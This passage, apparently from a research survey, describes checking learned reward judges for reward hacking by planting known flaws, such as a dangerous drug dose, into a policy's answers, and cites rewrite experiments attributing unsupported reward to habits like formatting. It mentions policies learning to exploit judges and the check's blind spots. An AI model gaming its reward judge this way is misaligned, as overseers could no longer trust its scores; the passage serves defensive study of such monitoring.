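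### Secret test signals

Control engineers sometimes add a small secret signal to a plant's input and check whether the readings respond to it, because recorded or invented readings would not. This is a form of active diagnosis. Sheikhi and colleagues note that the best inputs are often too hard to compute.

If the method were copied directly, a judge that a policy has learned to exploit would still pass, because the judge responds to its input as it always has. A more useful version plants a known flaw in one of the policy's current answers. For example, a developer could change a correct drug dose to a dangerous one and see whether the score falls. Unlike an anchor item, this test uses the kind of text the policy is writing now. The policy cannot learn from the test if training never includes the altered answers.

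Wang and colleagues similarly used eight automatic rewrites, each of which removed one habit from an answer, such as its formatting or disclaimers, and left the rest unchanged. In one pairing, formatting accounted for 35 percent of the reward that quality did not support. But together the eight rewrites explained at most 30 percent in any pairing, partly because some habits, such as concluding summaries, added more to quality than to reward. Most of the unsupported reward came from habits that no rewrite removed, and developers can likewise plant only flaws that someone has thought of.
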